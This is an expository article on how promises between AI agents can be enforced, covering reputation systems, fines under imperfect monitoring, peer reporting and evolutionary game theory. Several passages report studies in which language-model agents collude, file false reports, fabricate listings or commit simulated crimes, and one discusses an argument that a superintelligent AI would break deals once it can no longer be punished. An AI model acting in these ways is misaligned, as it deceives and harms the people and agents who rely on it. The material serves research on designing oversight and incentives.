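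An agent can also keep its name while its owner replaces the model behind it. Its record then describes the old model's behavior. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that classical reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and do not directly address replaced code. Making every updated agent start again as a newcomer would solve this but would discourage owners from fixing faults.

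Copies of an agent can also praise each other, which is known as a *Sybil attack*. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers on three blockchains as taking part in this kind of coordination. Removing their feedback would leave 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum and 87% of those on Base with no valid feedback.

One remedy is to make good ratings expensive to fake. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calculates ratings from payments instead of reviews. A buyer sees a good rating for a service only if chains of payments connect that service to ones the buyer already trusts. The paper tests this method on 66 million payments by agents, worth $6.1 million in total, with simulated attackers. Manipulating the ratings that 813 buyers saw cost 20% of what those buyers spent, about 23 times as much as under a standard method that recommends what similar buyers chose. An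 attacker who could steal more than that would still profit.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead proposes tying each agent to a human principal, so that others can see when many agents share a principal. A reputation system could then disregard endorsements that all come from one person's agents. This resembles Friedman and Resnick's certificate, but the limit applies to the owner rather than the program. If breaches also count against the owner's other agents, making copies no longer protects future business.

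### When the stakes outgrow the penalty

A good reputation makes an agent's future business more valuable, but it also gives the agent more to steal. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, clients entrust more money to an agent with a better and longer record. Suppose the agent can earn a fee of 5% on that money by working honestly, or run off with 60% of it and lose a stake worth 20%. After subtracting the lost stake and the forgone fee, its immediate gain from cheating is 35% of the money, minus the cost of starting again. If starting again costs 7, cheating brings an immediate gain once clients entrust the agent with more than 20. The loss of future business may still deter the agent, but the fixed cost of starting again matters less as the entrusted sum grows.

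Some writers expect very capable AI systems to outgrow every penalty in this way. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay by staff of the research institute MIRI on the website If Anyone Builds It, considers an AI that people can still shut down. The AI offers them a large share of the future if they let it become a superintelligence, far more capable than any human. The essay advises them to refuse, because nobody can punish the AI for breaking its word once it is powerful enough.

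The argument is a version of the last-round problem. Ending a game at random usually solves that problem, but the essay argues that a party can sometimes tell that the others will never be able to retaliate. It compares this to European powers breaking treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist.

The argument needs several premises:

- The AI will not value keeping promises for its own sake, or will stop doing so as it grows. The writers accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, but doubt that a weaker version can bind a stronger one.
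- The AI will become strong enough to do without the people it made the deal with, and no third party will be able to punish it.
- People cannot verify in advance what the AI will do once it is strong.

The last premise matters because others could trust a sufficiently transparent agent without any threat of punishment. Researchers at MIRI designed a program, FairBot, that cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. They proved that two FairBots cooperate even if their code differs. The writers therefore think that superintelligences might keep deals with each other, but that people cannot read an AI's mind well enough to take part.

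In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä raises a related doubt about deals among AI systems when no single one dominates. If stakes rise, most agents will be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they plan to do later, so early honesty is weak evidence of later behaviour. When agents compete to expand, higher stakes also mean fewer future dealings, because one agent may be able to eliminate the others. This argument assumes that agents plan far ahead, that the largest stakes come late and that an agent that wins them no longer needs partners.

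Cooperation can survive rising stakes. With constant stakes and δ = 0.9, an agent that cheats loses future cooperation worth 9 times its gain. If each list is worth 5% more than the one before, it loses about 17 times its gain because later lists are worth more too, although the fine shrinks relative to the gain. Cooperation fails when one deal is large compared with everything that follows. If a single list is 100 times the usual size and only ordinary lists come after it, cheating on it gains 100 and loses 9.2, including a fine of 0.2.

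In reply to Leskelä, it follows that agents that deal with each other early can steer towards a world in which many small deals, rather than a few decisive ones, settle important matters. If the two agents split the large list into 100 ordinary ones and exchange each before starting the next, each act of cheating gains only 1 and still puts at least 9 at risk. Early honesty may also become more informative than Leskelä expects. If nobody took it as a sign of good faith, agents that planned to cheat later would have less reason to act honestly at first, and those that still did would be more trustworthy on average.

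Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a legal proposal along similar lines in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that under current law, people and AIs are likely to end up in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other. If AIs could make contracts, own property and sue for damages, the two sides could trade repeatedly on a small scale. Salib and Goldstein expect the long-run value of this trade to make peace the better strategy for both.

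This reply holds only if the important matters can be divided, and some may not be, such as control of a single essential resource. The agents must also start before any of them can win by force, and the stronger side must continue to gain more from trade than from taking what the others have. Finally, no agent can be able to turn the profits of many honest deals into a decisive lead before the others notice, because then the small deals would only postpone the last round.

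## Monitoring, wrongful penalties and escalation

A platform that sometimes mistakes honest work for cheating weakens its own fines. As noted earlier, if it fines an agent that breaks its promise with probability q, and one that keeps it with probability w, keeping the promise is at least as good only if

(q − w)F ≥ g,

where g = 1 in the supplier deal.

Suppose the platform catches a breach with probability q = 0.8, wrongly fines an honest agent with probability w = 0.1, and sets the fine at F = 1. With an honest partner, an honest agent earns 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 on average and a cheat earns 3 − 0.8 = 2.2. Better detection alone cannot remove this advantage, because a cheat would still earn 3 − 1 = 2 if the platform caught every breach. A higher fine can, but it must be at least 1/(0.8 − 0.1), or about 1.43. Honest agents would pay that fine in one deal out of ten, losing an average of about 0.14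 per deal.

| Monitoring | q | w | Smallest sufficient fine | Honest agent's loss per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.43 | 0.14 |
| Catches every breach | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| Makes half as many wrongful findings | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.33 | 0.07 |
| Acts on weaker evidence | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| Demands stronger evidence | 0.70 | 0.02 | 1.47 | 0.03 |

At the smallest sufficient fine, an honest agent loses w/(q − w), which depends only on the ratio of q to w. A platform that can charge any fine should therefore accept missing a few more breaches if this prevents most of its wrongful fines, as in the last row. A platform that cannot charge more than 1.45 cannot do this, because it needs a large difference between q and w.

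The fine can also be too high. Honest agents gain only 1 from cooperating, and if the platform wrongly fines them with probability w = 0.1, a fine of 10 cancels that gain on average. If the platform is less than twice as likely to fine a cheater as an honest agent, no fine can both deter cheating and leave honest agents better off than if everyone cheated.

These losses apply when the platform keeps the fines. If each fine goes to the other agent instead, honest partners on average receive as much in wrongful fines as they pay. But each partner then has a reason to accuse the other falsely, as with forfeited deposits.

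### Fines that rise with each offence

Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, found that lasting institutions often punish a first offence lightly and later ones more severely. Suppose a platform fines the first breach 0.2 and adds 0.2 to the fine for each further one. It detects every breach and, for now, never finds a breach where there was none. After the fines, the first four breaches still gain an agent 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The fifth breaks even, and the sixth loses 0.2. The agent can therefore cheat four times, gain 2 in total and keep its promises from then on.

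*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) analyses a similar rule in a prisoner's dilemma where defecting also gains 1. Each defection incurs a penalty of λk, where k is the player's count of defections and λ sets the severity. Cooperation becomes dominant once λk exceeds 1. If the count includes the current defection, λk first exceeds 1 at the sixth defection for λ = 0.2, and at the first for any λ above 1.

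Harré expects forward-looking agents, and AI systems in particular, to avoid even lightly punished offences because the penalties accumulate. This doesn't follow in the supplier deal. An agent that plans to stop never pays the higher fine for the next breach, so a forward-looking agent still commits the four cheap breaches. Looking ahead may only help it time them better, by saving them for lists on which cheating gains more than usual.

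The length of the record determines how often an agent can repeat the lightly penalised breaches. If offences expire after ten lists, an agent can cheat on four lists in a row, keep its word until all four offences have expired, and start again. Over 100 lists it gains 16, provided its partners keep dealing with it. A record that covers 50 lists reduces this gain to 4, and a permanent record reduces it to 2. A permanent record therefore prevents nearly all cheating in a long agreement, though it does not deter the first breach, and prevents none in an agreement of four lists.

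If the platform sometimes fines agents wrongly, a permanent record can deter even the first breach, because each entry raises every later wrongful fine by 0.2. At w = 0.1, a breach adds about 0.02 to the agent's expected fines per later list, so the first breach is unprofitable for an agent that expects more than 40 to 50 further lists. But honest agents also accumulate wrongful entries. An honest agent pays about 12 in fines over 100 lists and about 1,020 over 1,000 lists, which is more than the 1,000 it gains from cooperation over those 1,000 lists.

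Letting offences expire after ten lists avoids this. With q = 0.8 and w = 0.1, an honest agent then loses about 0.04 per list, compared with 0.14 under the flat fine of 1.43. An agent that cheats on every list pays 1.31 per list, more than it gains. The scheme is still weak against an agent that cheats only occasionally. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper from 2026, argues that sanctions between AI agents should be proportional and reversible. An escalating fine with an expiring record meets both conditions.

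Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested escalating penalties on pairs of language models that ran competing firms. Each firm repeatedly chose how much to produce of two goods. Without intervention, the firms often divided the market, each specialising in one good. In one version, a program monitored the published quantities for signs of market division. It first warned a firm, then fined it and finally suspended it. Firms could return to good standing by competing again.

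Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the 90 runs without rules and in 5.6% of the 90 runs with the enforcement program. An unenforced ban written into the firms' prompts brought no reliable improvement. The firms under enforcement also received a notice every round about their status and how to improve it, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the reminders.

### When competitors do the reporting

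A platform that cannot inspect every deal may ask agents to report each other. The rate of wrongful findings then depends partly on whether agents report honestly, and an agent that profits from a competitor's punishment has a reason to make false reports.

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this in three simulated settings: marketing on social media, chatbot services competing for users, and fishing in a shared lake. Half the agents in each run were inclined to follow the rules. The other half ran on models that the researchers had either trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these settings, or prompted to win at all costs. Under the simplest rule, a single report removed the accused agent for the rest of the run.

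The badly trained agents filed false reports against competitors in the marketing and chatbot settings without being trained to. As a result, the rule removed well-behaved agents nearly as fast as violators. In the fishing setting, the same kind of agent mostly reported accurately. An agent that shares a lake benefits when the platform removes those who overfish, whereas a marketing agent benefits from the removal of any competitor.

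Ye and Steinhardt then compared this rule with four others. The table shows how well each rule singled out violators when the bad agents were the badly trained ones. Removing agents at random would score 1.

| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every report removes the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| A small language model checks each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| The same, and a rejected report removes the reporter | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
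| Reports count according to the reporter's reliability | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| The same, and each further false report lowers reliability more | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing agents whose reports fail treats an honest mistake like deliberate abuse, and in the chatbot setting this did worse than chance. But it did best in several settings where the prompt pointed agents towards abusing the reports, because it soon removed frequent abusers. The last rule in the table came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent, so it is the safest choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind of agents it will face.

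Under both reliability rules, the platform adds up the reliability of everyone who has reported an agent and checks the accusation once the sum reaches two-thirds. In the simpler version, an agent with v confirmed and n rejected reports has a reliability of

(2 + v)/(3 + v + n).

A newcomer starts with a reliability of two-thirds, so its first report is enough to trigger a check. An agent that files equal numbers of true and false reports stays above one-half no matter how many it files. The escalating version replaces n, the number of rejected reports, with k(1 + 2 + … + n), where k is a fixed weight. With k = 3, an agent with three confirmed and three rejected reports has a reliability of 0.21 instead of 0.56.

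This escalation has the same weakness as a permanent record of fines. With k = 3, an honest agent that is wrong in one report out of ten has a reliability of 0.36 after 100 reports and 0.06 after 1,000, so the platform eventually gives it almost no weight. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, too short for this to matter much. A platform that used the rule for longer would need to let old mistakes expire.

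### A platform that sees only complaints

No one can check a report if only the accused knows the facts. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a marketplace in which language models write product listings and the platform never learns which claims are true, only what share of each seller's buyers complain. Some satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and misled buyers complain less often about sellers with good ratings. Even when instructed to be honest, the models had fabrication rates of 63% to 80% under competitive pressure.

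In the design that Yang and colleagues propose, a seller's rating r, between 0 and 1, recovers slowly by itself and falls each round by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

D is the share of buyers who complain, τ is the share the platform tolerates, and c sets the overall severity of the penalty. In the main simulations, about 5% of satisfied buyers complain and the platform tolerates 7.5%. The factor 1 + λr compensates for buyers' trust in highly rated sellers. With λ at about 3.6, each complaint above the tolerated share penalizes a seller with a perfect rating about 4.6 times as much as one with a rating of zero.

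Honest sellers kept all of their sales under this rule. They kept 89% to 96% under the five other penalties that Yang and colleagues tried, none of which tolerated false complaints in this way. The rule protects small sellers less well. If a seller has 20 satisfied buyers and each has a 5% chance of complaining, two or more will complain about a quarter of the time, and two complaints are already a 10% complaint rate.

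The tolerance also lets sellers tell some lies without being penalized. If 80% of misled buyers complain, a seller can mislead about 3% of its buyers before complaints exceed 7.5%. If only 10% of misled buyers complain, it can mislead half of them. When misled buyers are hardly more likely to complain than satisfied ones, no penalty deters lying, however large, because complaints never reach the level that triggers it.

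The penalty protected buyers mainly by reducing dishonest sellers' sales. By itself, it barely changed what the models wrote. They changed their listings only when a drop in their rating was followed by a short note prompting them to reconsider what might have caused it. With the note kept in memory, fabrication fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. A neutral note at the same moments had almost no effect.

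The condition (q − w)F ≥ g assumes that an agent knows what penalty to expect for a breach. These models apparently didn't connect their falling ratings with their false claims, so even a penalty that meets the condition could fail to deter them. A platform could include such a note when it tells a seller that its rating has dropped, although the seller's owner could filter the note out.

### Certain proof and unreported breaches

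When enforcement depends on reports, q is the chance that somebody reports a breach multiplied by the chance that the report leads to proof. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, raised the chance of proof in a simulated town of ten agents, all run by the same Grok model. The agents could work, talk, vote, punch, intimidate, rob and commit arson. In one version, proof depended on witnesses, with success rates taken from Australian crime statistics. In the other, a signed record of every action proved any reported crime.

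The record raised the share of reports that led to proof from 42% to 92%, and the remaining 8% matched no crime. Over five runs of each version, crimes fell from 154 to 118. But one agent, Anchor, which was instructed in its profile to create conflict, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and typically committed its next crime within an hour of simulated time. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that sanctions did not change the behaviour of the agents that received them.

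Their own rough calculation suggests another explanation, that the expected penalty was smaller than the gain. Intimidating somebody, the most common crime, gained an agent 80 points of influence, and a proven report took away 210. Victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points with the signed record and 34 with witnesses. An agent that only counted points would have continued too. To deter such an agent, others would have had to report at least 38% of intimidations with the signed record, or 78% with witnesses.

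The experiment therefore cannot show whether Anchor would have ignored a sufficient penalty. Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute the fall in crime to the other agents, whose crimes fell from 28 to 11. By subtraction, Anchor's crimes also fell, from 126 to 107, but this difference may be due to chance because the runs varied so much. The prompts also told agents how certain proof was, so the fall may be due to this announcement rather than the proof.

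Offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. In an earlier study in the same town, agents had to walk to a police station to file a report, and they reported only 16% of crimes with witness proof and 4% with the signed record. A report benefits everyone the offender might harm next, but only the reporter has to make the effort and risk revenge.

### Who punishes, and why

Punishing a cheat creates the same problem, since each agent would prefer to leave it to others. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a market in which 18 agents run by DeepSeek-V3 could earn only by bartering with each other. From round 51, they added agents that always cheated. The table shows the average earnings of the other agents.

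| Enforcement | Rounds 1–50 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 318 | 1,209 |
| Agents can pay 1 to take 3 from another agent | 189 | 685 |
| Agents can pay 1 to bring a complaint to a court | 206 | 852 |
| A program issues warnings, rising fines and suspensions | 318 | 1,288 |

Ng and Shen attribute the result in the second row to agents leaving punishment to others, and the result in the third to the filing fee and the fine of 2 for an invalid complaint. Neither explanation is complete. If agents had just not punished or complained, they should have earned about as much as without enforcement, but they earned much less even in the first 50 rounds, before any of the added cheats arrived. Fear of the fee is also puzzling, because the court checked complaints against a public record and paid successful victims 3. The agents may have punished each other too much or traded less because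 of the extra options. Each row comes from a single run, so the program's small lead over no enforcement may be due to chance.

A specialised enforcer avoids the problem of everyone waiting for others to punish, but it also needs a reason to act. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020) models k producers and one enforcer who meet every round. A producer that contributes x loses x and gives each of the others a benefit b(x). The enforcer can then give up y to take h(y) from a producer.

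Suppose the enforcer punishes any producer that contributes less than agreed, and everyone then carries on as before. If the enforcer ever fails to punish, all producers stop contributing for good. The highest contribution x and punishment y that this threat can support satisfy

x = h(y) and y = kb(x) × δ/(1 − δ).

The first equation sets the punishment equal to what a producer saves by contributing nothing. The second sets the enforcer's expense equal to the value of all future contributions it would lose by doing nothing.

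If the other producers also punish the offender by withholding their contributions for a while, the enforcer will spend less on punishment. It benefits from those contributions too, so it has less to gain from restoring order when a breach reduces them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that adding this withholding to the enforcer's punishment helps only if the enforcer is inefficient, meaning that the last unit it spends takes less than one unit from the offender.

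For example, suppose that there are two producers, that b(x) = √x, and that everyone values the next round at 15% of the current one. The table gives the highest contribution per producer that each arrangement can sustain.

| Arrangement | Each unit spent takes 2 from the offender | Each unit spent takes 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The enforcer punishes once and contributions continue | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| The enforcer punishes and the other producer withholds its contribution for one round | 0.31 | 0.06 |
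| The enforcer becomes a third producer, and any shortfall ends all contributions | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Withholding contributions lowers cooperation from 0.50 to 0.31 when the enforcer is efficient. The group does best if an inefficient enforcer produces instead of enforcing.

Relying on agents to withdraw cooperation is also riskier when they make mistakes. If each of two supplier agents has a 10% chance per list of looking like a cheat, and any suspected breach ends their cooperation for good, cooperation breaks down after about five lists on average. With an enforcer, an agent's mistake ends cooperation only if the enforcer also fails to respond to it.

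A platform for AI agents can have the same reason to enforce promises as the enforcer in this model. If it earns 0.05 per deal and investigating a breach costs 0.5, it will investigate if ignoring the breach would drive away more than ten future deals. This incentive exists only if users notice bad enforcement and respond to it, which the agents in the simulated town did not do.

In their last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations and let one organisation run the platform. While the platform was honest, it blocked every attempted crime. The researchers then had it exempt that organisation's agents from the rules, delete the evidence and accuse innocent agents from the other two organisations. The exempt agents committed 71 crimes. The platform upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, but upheld all 55 of its own false accusations.

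The agents of the other organisations complained more on the second day than on the first, although no complaint had succeeded. They did not retaliate, and nobody proposed expelling an agent of the dishonest organisation. They had no other platform to move to and only two simulated days to react, so agents with more options might discipline a dishonest enforcer better.

When each organisation instead checked every action against its own copy of the signed record, the same tricks led to no crimes and no wrongful sanctions. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind this record, and the agents had no way to attack it.

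## Whether promise-keepers survive in a changing population

A penalty of 1.5 for every breach makes keeping a promise the better choice in the supplier deal. But an owner can also pick an agent that works honestly without asking for promises. Among promise-keepers, this agent earns as much as they do, or slightly more if arranging a binding promise costs something. Owners who copy the most profitable agents will gradually switch to it. Once few agents ask for promises, an agent that cheats whenever no promise binds it gets 3 from most partners, so owners switch to that agent. Cooperation then collapses, even though no agent has broken a promise and the penalty is still 1.5.

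Evolutionary game theory studies which kinds of agents can accumulate in a population and what they make possible, which an equilibrium between two fixed agents does not show. Researchers list the kinds of agents, calculate what each earns on average against the current mixture, and let the more profitable kinds spread. In most of the models below, an owner compares its agent's earnings with those of another agent and copies that agent with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other agent earns and β sets how strongly earnings affect the choice. Owners also occasionally try a kind at random, so the population never settles permanently, and researchers report how much of the time each kind prevails. Heller and Sturrock let the aversion to breaking promises evolve, whereas the models below fix the penalty and let agents evolve in whether they ask for, accept and keep promises.

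### Five kinds of agents

Han, Pereira and Santos (2012), in *The Emergence of Commitments and Cooperation*, applied this method to one-off prisoner's dilemmas. Their main example has the payoffs of the supplier deal, with 1 subtracted from each. The model has four kinds of agents:

- *Proposers* ask their partner to commit to cooperation and pay a cost ε to arrange the deal. They cooperate if the partner accepts and refuse to play if it doesn't.
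- *Cooperators* accept any proposal and always cooperate, but never propose.
- *Defectors* reject proposals and always cheat.
- *False acceptors* accept proposals and cheat anyway. They then pay the proposer compensation F.

*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) added *free-riders*, which cooperate if another agent proposes and pays for the deal, and cheat otherwise.

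The table shows what each row's agent earns in the supplier deal when it meets each column's agent. When two proposers meet, one of them pays ε, so each pays ε/2 on average. An agent that refuses to play earns 1, the value of the unchecked list.

| | Proposer | Cooperator | Defector | False acceptor | Free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposer** | 2 − ε/2 | 2 − ε | 1 | F − ε | 2 − ε |
| **Cooperator** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
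| **Defector** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **False acceptor** | 3 − F | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Free-rider** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### How much compensation keeps false acceptors out

Suppose a share x of the population are proposers and the rest are false acceptors. A proposer earns x(2 − ε/2) + (1 − x)(F − ε) on average, and a false acceptor earns x(3 − F) + (1 − x). Proposers do better when

F > 1 + ε(1 − x/2).

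The 1 is the gain from breach, and ε(1 − x/2) is the average payoff a proposer gives up to arrange a deal. Compensation has to cover both, so if arranging a deal lowers the proposer's payoff at all, a fine equal to the gain from breach is too small.

The papers' formulas agree with this. The 2013 condition requires proposers to do better when the population is evenly split. In the supplier deal, it reduces to F > 1 + 3ε/4, the formula above with x = 1/2. The 2012 paper also gives the condition for a single proposer to be more likely to take over a population of false acceptors than it would be by luck alone. That condition reduces to F > 1 + 5ε/6, the same formula with x = 1/3. If the proposer receives compensation only with probability q, Han and colleagues replace F by qF.

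Whether the victim receives the fine greatly affects the threshold in a population, although it had no effect in a single deal between two agents. If the platform destroys the fine, a cheated proposer is left with −ε, and the same calculation gives F > (1 + ε(1 − x/2))/x. The next table uses ε = 0.2.

| Share of proposers | Penalty needed if the victim receives it | Penalty needed if it is destroyed |
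|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 1.15 | 2.30 |
| 10% | 1.19 | 11.90 |

When proposers are rare, compensation still protects them. A fine that is destroyed instead of being paid to the proposer only hurts cheats, who then seldom meet anyone who would have them fined. Han and colleagues found a similar gap between proposers and agents that pay to punish cheats without a prior agreement. With a cost of about 0.05, those agents needed a penalty of about 14 to produce as much cooperation as proposers did.

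Han and colleagues calculated in 2012 that, with F = 4 and ε = 0.05, a population of 100 would consist of proposers 77% of the time. Applying their method to smaller penalties gives approximately the first three rows below. Free-riders are not included.

| Penalty | Proposers | Cooperators | Defectors | False acceptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | under 1% | 15% | 84% |
| 1 | 11% | under 1% | 16% | 73% |
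| 1.2 | 69% | 2% | 20% | 9% |
| 4 | 77% | 2% | 19% | 2% |

Nearly all of the change happens as the penalty rises from 1 to 1.2. Raising it further adds little, because the remaining failures are the kind described at the start of this section. Cooperators avoid the arrangement cost and slowly replace proposers, and both kinds of cheats then exploit the cooperators.

With a penalty of 0.2, promise-keeping keeps returning but never lasts. False acceptors get 2.8 from every proposer and soon drive proposers out. With no proposers left to cheat, false acceptors earn 1, the same as defectors, so which of the two becomes more common depends only on chance. If defectors take over, a few proposers can spread again by cooperating with each other, until the next false acceptor appears.

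### Agents that let others pay for the deal

Free-riders never incur a penalty because they keep every promise they make. In a population of proposers, each proposer earns 2 − ε/2 and a free-rider earns 2, so free-riders can always enter the population. Their number is limited because two free-riders who meet have no deal and defect against each other. The two types earn the same when the share of proposers is (1 − ε)/(1 − ε/2), which is 89% for ε = 0.2, and nearly everyone still cooperates at that point.

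If ε, the payoff a proposer gives up to arrange a commitment, is above 2/3, free-riders do better than proposers in an evenly split population. As proposers become scarce, free-riders cheat each other more often and have no advantage over plain defectors. Han and colleagues found that once F is high enough, ε determines how much cooperation survives.

They suggest that proposers insist the partner pay half of the cost and refuse the deal otherwise. In the supplier deal, proposers can then avoid being outcompeted for any ε below 2, and the compensation needed falls from 1 + 3ε/4 to 1 + ε/4. *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas* (2015) explores another way to reduce the cost of arranging deals, in which an agent first tries to predict its partner's behavior and proposes a deal only when it is unsure.

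Free-riders can even be useful, depending on when the proposer pays for a deal. In *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017) compared deals in which the proposer pays after the partner accepts with deals in which it pays beforehand, as a client might pay a lawyer to draft a contract that the other side then rejects. When proposers paid after acceptance, they did not need free-riders, which slightly lowered cooperation. When they paid beforehand, defectors took over if the researchers removed free-riders from the model.

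A lone proposer that pays beforehand earns only 1 − ε among defectors, who earn 1, so it cannot spread. But when nobody proposes, free-riders earn as much as defectors, and their numbers can grow by chance. Once they make up more than a share ε of the population, a new proposer meets enough willing partners to earn more than 1. If a platform lets agents ask for free whether others would sign, before anyone pays for escrow or a contract, proposers no longer depend on this chance growth to spread.

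Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues also simulated longer relationships in which agents sometimes cheated by mistake and could keep the agreement going by paying for an apology, which acts as a small penalty. When an apology cost less than roughly the cost of cooperating (1 in the supplier deal), agents that accepted deals, cheated and apologised took over the population.

### When the partners should do different things

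In coordination problems, a commitment may not need a fine. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) models two firms that each adopt one of two technologies for the same market. With one set of parameters, the firms earn 5 and 1 if they choose differently, 2 each if both choose the better technology, and nothing if both choose the worse one. Their combined earnings are highest when they choose differently, but neither wants to be the one that earns 1.

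A proposer therefore offers a deal in which one firm pays the other so that both get the same amount. With ε = 0.2, each gets 2.9. A firm that accepts the worse technology and then adopts the better one forfeits the payment and gets 2 − F, so breaching leaves it 0.9 worse off even if F is zero. In this example, proposers can resist false acceptors if F > (3ε − 2)/4, so no penalty is needed when ε is below 2/3. With ε = 1, a penalty just above 0.25 is enough.

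However, the model assumes that firms make the agreed payment. A firm that has agreed to adopt the better technology and pay the other about 2 could adopt it and keep the money. A fine of 0.25 would not prevent this, but escrow would, because the sum is known in advance and a program can check whether it has arrived. The deal thus replaces a promise that may be hard to enforce with one that is easier to enforce.

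With more firms, the arrangement cost becomes the main obstacle. In a group of five where the market has room for two users of the better technology, proposers can hold off firms that refuse all deals as long as ε is below 12, but they can hold off firms that accept deals and never propose any only if ε is below about 1.05. Ogbo and colleagues left false acceptors out of this version because they had done so badly with two players, so its results don't show how low penalties affect groups. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) instead has a third party arrange the deal and charge the players that join, so there is no proposer for others to exploit.

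### Agreements that need enough members

Many agreements take effect only once enough parties have joined. Flores and Han (2024) modelled such agreements in *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives*. They placed 10,000 agents on a grid, where each agent played with its neighbours in overlapping groups of five and copied only those neighbours. An agent could contribute 1 to a common pot, which was multiplied by r and divided equally. Before playing, each agent decided whether to commit to contributing. If enough group members committed, the agreement took effect, and an institution fined those who had committed but did not contribute.

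An agent that breaks its commitment gains 1 − r/5, because it saves its contribution but gets back less from the pot. With r = 3.6, this gain is 0.28. The cheats in a group split a fixed total fine. If the total is 0.95 (0.19 per member, a value that Flores and Han used), a lone cheat pays all of it, more than three times its gain. If all five members cheat, each pays 0.19, which is less than the gain.

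An agent can avoid the fine by not committing, but whether this benefits it depends on how many members must commit for the agreement to take effect. If two are enough, a defector can let others commit and benefit from their contributions. If all five must commit, a single refusal cancels the agreement, and agents that contribute only under an agreement keep their money. A defector can then exploit them only by committing, which exposes it to the fine. Cooperation was therefore highest when fines were strong and many members had to commit.

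With weak fines, by contrast, cooperation survived under the least favourable values of r when the agreement needed three or four members out of five. Flores and Han attribute this to agents that adjust their contribution depending on whether an agreement has formed, and so avoid some of the exploitation that unconditional cooperators suffer. With a threshold of three, however, cooperation never became dominant, whatever the fine.

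When both r and the fine were very low, the population could go round in a cycle:

1. Agents that commit and cheat replace agents that keep their commitments, because the fine is smaller than the gain.
2. Agents that refuse to commit replace the cheats, because they contribute just as little and pay no fines.
3. Promise-keepers replace the refusers, because they contribute in groups made up of their own kind and withhold contributions elsewhere.

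A weak fine deters no breaches, but it supports some cooperation by making cheats earn slightly less than agents that refuse to promise. If the fine is too weak to do this, refusers replace cheats so slowly that promise-keepers die out first, and defection takes over. A strong fine eliminates the cheats and stops the cycle, so the promise-keepers remain. For most values of r, the cycles contained hardly any cooperation. They mattered mainly when all five members had to commit and r was close to 1, and for small fines at thresholds of three and four.

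Rewarding agents that kept their commitments worked about equally well at every threshold. Defectors can avoid a fine by not committing, but they cannot earn a reward that way.

### When agents may leave after promising

Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, let agents leave after committing. If either agent leaves, both get a payoff between those for mutual cheating and mutual cooperation, which is between 1 and 2 in the supplier deal. Both also lose ε once they have committed.

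Without any reward or penalty, agents were somewhat more willing to commit when they had the right to leave, but most then left and hardly any cooperated. An agent that can still leave risks less by committing, but for the same reason its partner can infer very little from the commitment.

Song and Han then added a reward for keeping the commitment instead of a fine for breaking it. Within a deal, the two have the same effect on the choice between cooperating and cheating. When leaving brought only 0.1 more than mutual cheating and only cooperation earned the reward, cooperation became widespread at a reward of about 0.75. That is less than the gain of 1 from breaking the commitment, so an agent in a deal still did better by cheating. The payoffs suggest a cycle like the one on the grid. Two cheats who commit to each other lose ε and get nothing in return, so agents that leave or refuse to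 commit can replace them. Promise-keepers can then spread among those agents.

A more lenient rule also rewarded agents that committed and then left, and some agents did so. This rule produced less cooperation, but the population as a whole earned more when leaving was valuable and the reward was at most 0.5. Sandholm and Lesser's contracts, which charge agents for leaving, rest on the same trade-off. The lenient rule instead rewards agents that leave, so a platform using it would have to keep the reward small to avoid attracting agents that join only to collect it and leave.

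### Joint promises without compensation

Krellner and Han (2025), in *Words are not Wind*, argue that joint commitments can solve the prisoner's dilemma even if cheats owe no compensation. In their model, two agents meet by chance and each decides whether it is willing to commit. A public commitment forms only if both are willing, and forming it reduces each agent's payoff. They then play while everyone else watches. An agent's reputation becomes good if it cooperates under a joint commitment and bad if it cheats under one. What it does without a commitment does not affect its reputation.

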